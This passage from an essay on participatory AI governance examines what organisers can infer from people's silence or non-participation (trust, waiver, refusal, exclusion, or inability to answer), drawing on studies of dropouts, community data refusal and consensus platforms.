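In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defends a different standard, under which people tacitly consent if they do not actively dissent. Applied to AI, this standard would make complaints, boycotts and protests the main evidence of whether people consent. It is more plausible for a government, which everyone knows about, than for a model whose principles most affected people have never heard of.

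### Trust and waiver

Silence may instead express trust. Someone who thinks other people know more about chatbots may be happy to let them decide. If so, the organiser should leave her out of the total.

This inference fails if she is wrong about who the others are, for example if she expects a cross-section of the public and the participants are mostly enthusiasts. Baum describes a similar motive among AI designers, who may want to "pass the buck" on ethics to society as a whole, although they still have to decide whose views count. A trusting non-voter leaves that decision to the organiser, perhaps without realising it. To find out who really trusts the participants, the organiser could describe them and add an option such as "I am content for these people to decide".

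A person can also waive her right to be heard. She then can't complain that she had no say, though she need not trust the participants or like their decision. This too supports counting only the people who took part. But nobody can knowingly waive a right she has never heard of, and many people may not have that right. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that people should have a right to take part in governing AI. It also notes that late consultation often feels tokenistic because participants can no longer do much to change the fundamental design decisions.

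A waiver also covers only the question the organiser asked. A person who ignores a survey about a finished chatbot's tone has at most waived her say about its tone, not about whether the company should have built it. She has not given up protection from harm either, just as someone who skips a local election still expects the council to keep her street safe.

### Refusing to take part

Some people stay away because they object to the exercise itself. Critics of participatory design, the practice of involving affected people in designing technology, have given them several reasons to. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an appearance of public involvement hides exploitation or lends legitimacy to a project. They describe three kinds of participation:

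- **Work:** People produce or label data, often without pay or consent. For example, they identify objects in photographs to prove to a website that they are human.
- **Consultation:** Experts hold short sessions with the people affected, and may not act on what they hear.
- **Justice:** Designers and communities form long-term partnerships. As *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises this idea, communities help decide whether to build a model at all.

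*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example from the 1920s, when the British empire ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used their involvement to claim legitimacy. The paper also quotes Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim "that all sides were considered" when only some sides benefit.

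If the organiser has already made the decision, no counting rule will help. A 95% response rate could even make matters worse by strengthening a false claim of public support. Birhane and colleagues add that exercises run by private companies, however well designed or carried out, cannot replace democratic politics.

They therefore regard deliberate abstention, collective refusal and silent protest as forms of participation. Their example is a Māori language project in New Zealand. Over 10 days in 2018, speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. The community then refused to share the data with companies, because it did not want people with no connection to the language to shape its future. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) defends a right of refusal for such communities, drawing on the United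 Nations declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples.

Reading silence as refusal seems to support an absolute majority rule, which counts absence as a no. That rule may suit someone who thinks nobody should build the system. It would misrepresent the Māori speakers, who wanted language technology but objected to outside companies controlling it. It would also include people in a count they had refused to join. An organiser could instead publish the number of declared refusals and their reasons alongside the result, and hold a separate vote on whether to build the system.

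People can refuse freely only if they lose little by refusing. In *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026), researchers offered entrepreneurs an AI tool for business planning and asked to collect data on how they used it. Users could opt out and keep full access to the tool, and 18 of the 48 did. If access had depended on taking part, some of those 18 might have agreed reluctantly, and the record would not have shown their reluctance. Sloane and colleagues similarly recommend that developers ask users for consent, let them opt out and offer to pay those who contribute.

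### Asking people why they stayed away

Only a few researchers have studied the people who left their projects. In *Not For Me*, Waycott, Vetere and colleagues (2016) gave socially isolated older Australians an iPad app for sharing photographs and messages. Of the 26 people who joined, 10 soon left. Three had become more seriously ill and two gave no reason. The researchers learned about the other five through interviews, phone calls and messages.

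Poor health or caring for a spouse left some of the five with little energy for the app. Some felt they were failing to learn it. Others did not share the project's aim of making them less isolated. When the researchers asked one woman whether she ever felt disconnected from society, she replied, "yes, but that is a good thing".

Waycott and colleagues combined these people's stories into three semi-fictional characters to protect their privacy. One of them, Abigail, puts the iPad in another room but avoids formally withdrawing because she doesn't want to admit that she found it difficult. The app's usage records would not have distinguished her from someone who disliked the project. Better support might have kept Abigail involved, but it would not have helped the woman who was content to be disconnected.

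In *Participatory, not Punitive*, Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026) asked students in a US graduate design course to write rules for using AI in coursework. Of the 21 students enrolled, 8 took part in three workshops. The researchers also interviewed two who had declined because of scheduling conflicts or dissenting views on AI. These seem to be the students the paper calls P9 and P10, who were often stricter than the participants.

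Most of the participants disliked having to submit logs of their AI conversations, and their rules replaced the logs with a two- or three-sentence summary. P9 wanted to keep the logs because they make dishonesty harder. The participants also wanted the course to teach AI skills for the workplace, but P10 thought it should teach students to design without AI. If the researchers had listened only to the people who came, the class would have looked more united than it was. The views of the other 11 students are unknown.

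The workshops also showed that students hesitated to ask their instructors what the AI rules meant, for fear that a question might sound like a confession of cheating. Their silence in class was therefore poor evidence that they understood or accepted the rules. Seki and colleagues kept teaching staff out of the workshops and did not let the professor in charge hear the recordings. Under these conditions, one student admitted to sometimes using ChatGPT for 80% to 90% of an assignment.

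Organisers can also give up on a platform. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after trying it once. The association's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw no substantive connection between the statements Polis had identified as consensus, and thought people could reach consensus only by talking in person. Participants on Polis cannot reply to one another's statements. Connor argues that the platform creates "illusions of consensus" by treating votes on isolated statements as public opinion.

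Connor relies mainly on public material, because the developers did not reply to her. If she is right, an organiser could have votes with no passes or blanks and still not know what the participants would agree to after discussion.

### Exclusion

Silence can also mean that people had no real chance to speak. Birhane and colleagues note that participatory projects typically miss the worst-off, including people with low literacy, little spare time or few connections. According to *RelAItionship Building* (2025), some groups are also hard to identify and contact, and have little incentive to take part. Even when disadvantaged people take part, they are more likely to answer "don't know".

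Reading silence as a sign that people faced obstacles supports keeping them in the total, giving more weight to similar people who answered, and spending money to reach the rest. But the organiser cannot infer what someone wants from the fact that they faced obstacles.

Many absences may have other causes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people were more willing to join a public deliberation if they were interested in politics and enjoyed thinking hard. Income, education and having young children at home made no detectable difference. However, the study measured willingness, not attendance, and a parent who is willing to come may still have no childcare.

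### People who cannot answer

Neither a two-year-old nor someone who will be born in 2150 can trust the participants, waive a right or refuse to take part. Their silence is therefore not evidence of consent or objection, and only trustees or fixed protections can represent their interests.

Parents are the obvious trustees for small children, but their authority has limits. Locke held that a father's promises cannot bind his children, who are free to choose a government when they come of age. By the same reasoning, a parent who votes on a chatbot for schools is judging the child's interests, not giving the child's consent. Parents and children may also have different values. Baum notes that young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people, so leaving children out could bias an AI's values. A developer could partly correct for this by reopening such decisions as the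 children grow up.

If trustees for future people had one vote for each person they represent, they would win every vote. If the world's population stayed at 8 billion and everyone lived for 80 years, the people born over the next 8,000 years would outnumber those alive today by 100 to 1. A narrower power, such as a veto over changes that are hard to undo, would be more workable. But future people cannot correct or dismiss a trustee who misjudges their interests.

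With fixed protections, no one has to guess how absent people would vote. Baum discusses self-driving cars that learn to drive from their passengers, who may want to go fast while other people, including future generations, suffer from the pollution. He cites a study in which energy efficiency varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. A limit on energy use would protect future people whatever today's passengers wanted, although people alive today would still have to set it.

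### If preferences are the wrong basis

The counting rules assume that an AI system's values should come from people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that adding up preferences may not show what is good for people or morally acceptable. They think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

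Some silences would be unimportant if the developer asked evaluators what standard the replies should meet. An evaluator who cannot choose between a blunt and a gentle reply to a patient may still be certain that a medical assistant must not hide a diagnosis. If both replies meet that standard, nobody needs to decide how to count her indecision.

Silence would matter more if the aim were an agreement among all stakeholders. One missing person out of 1,000 has little effect on an average, but the agreement would be incomplete without her. The organiser would then have to ask whether she agreed by saying nothing, and Simmons's conditions would apply again.

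A developer could avoid this problem by asking what people could reasonably accept, instead of what they did accept. Simmons discusses a similar idea from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. She reads Locke as saying that people must obey a government because it keeps to terms they would have agreed to, not because of anything they did. Simmons thinks this misreads Locke, but a developer could still apply the idea to AI. The test would cover children and future people as well as adults, and silence would count neither for nor against a principle.

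Somebody would still have to judge what the absent people could accept, and a developer that did this alone might attribute its own views to them. It would therefore need to hear from them, mainly to learn of objections it had missed. One person who explained how a principle would harm her could matter more than 600 people who said nothing.
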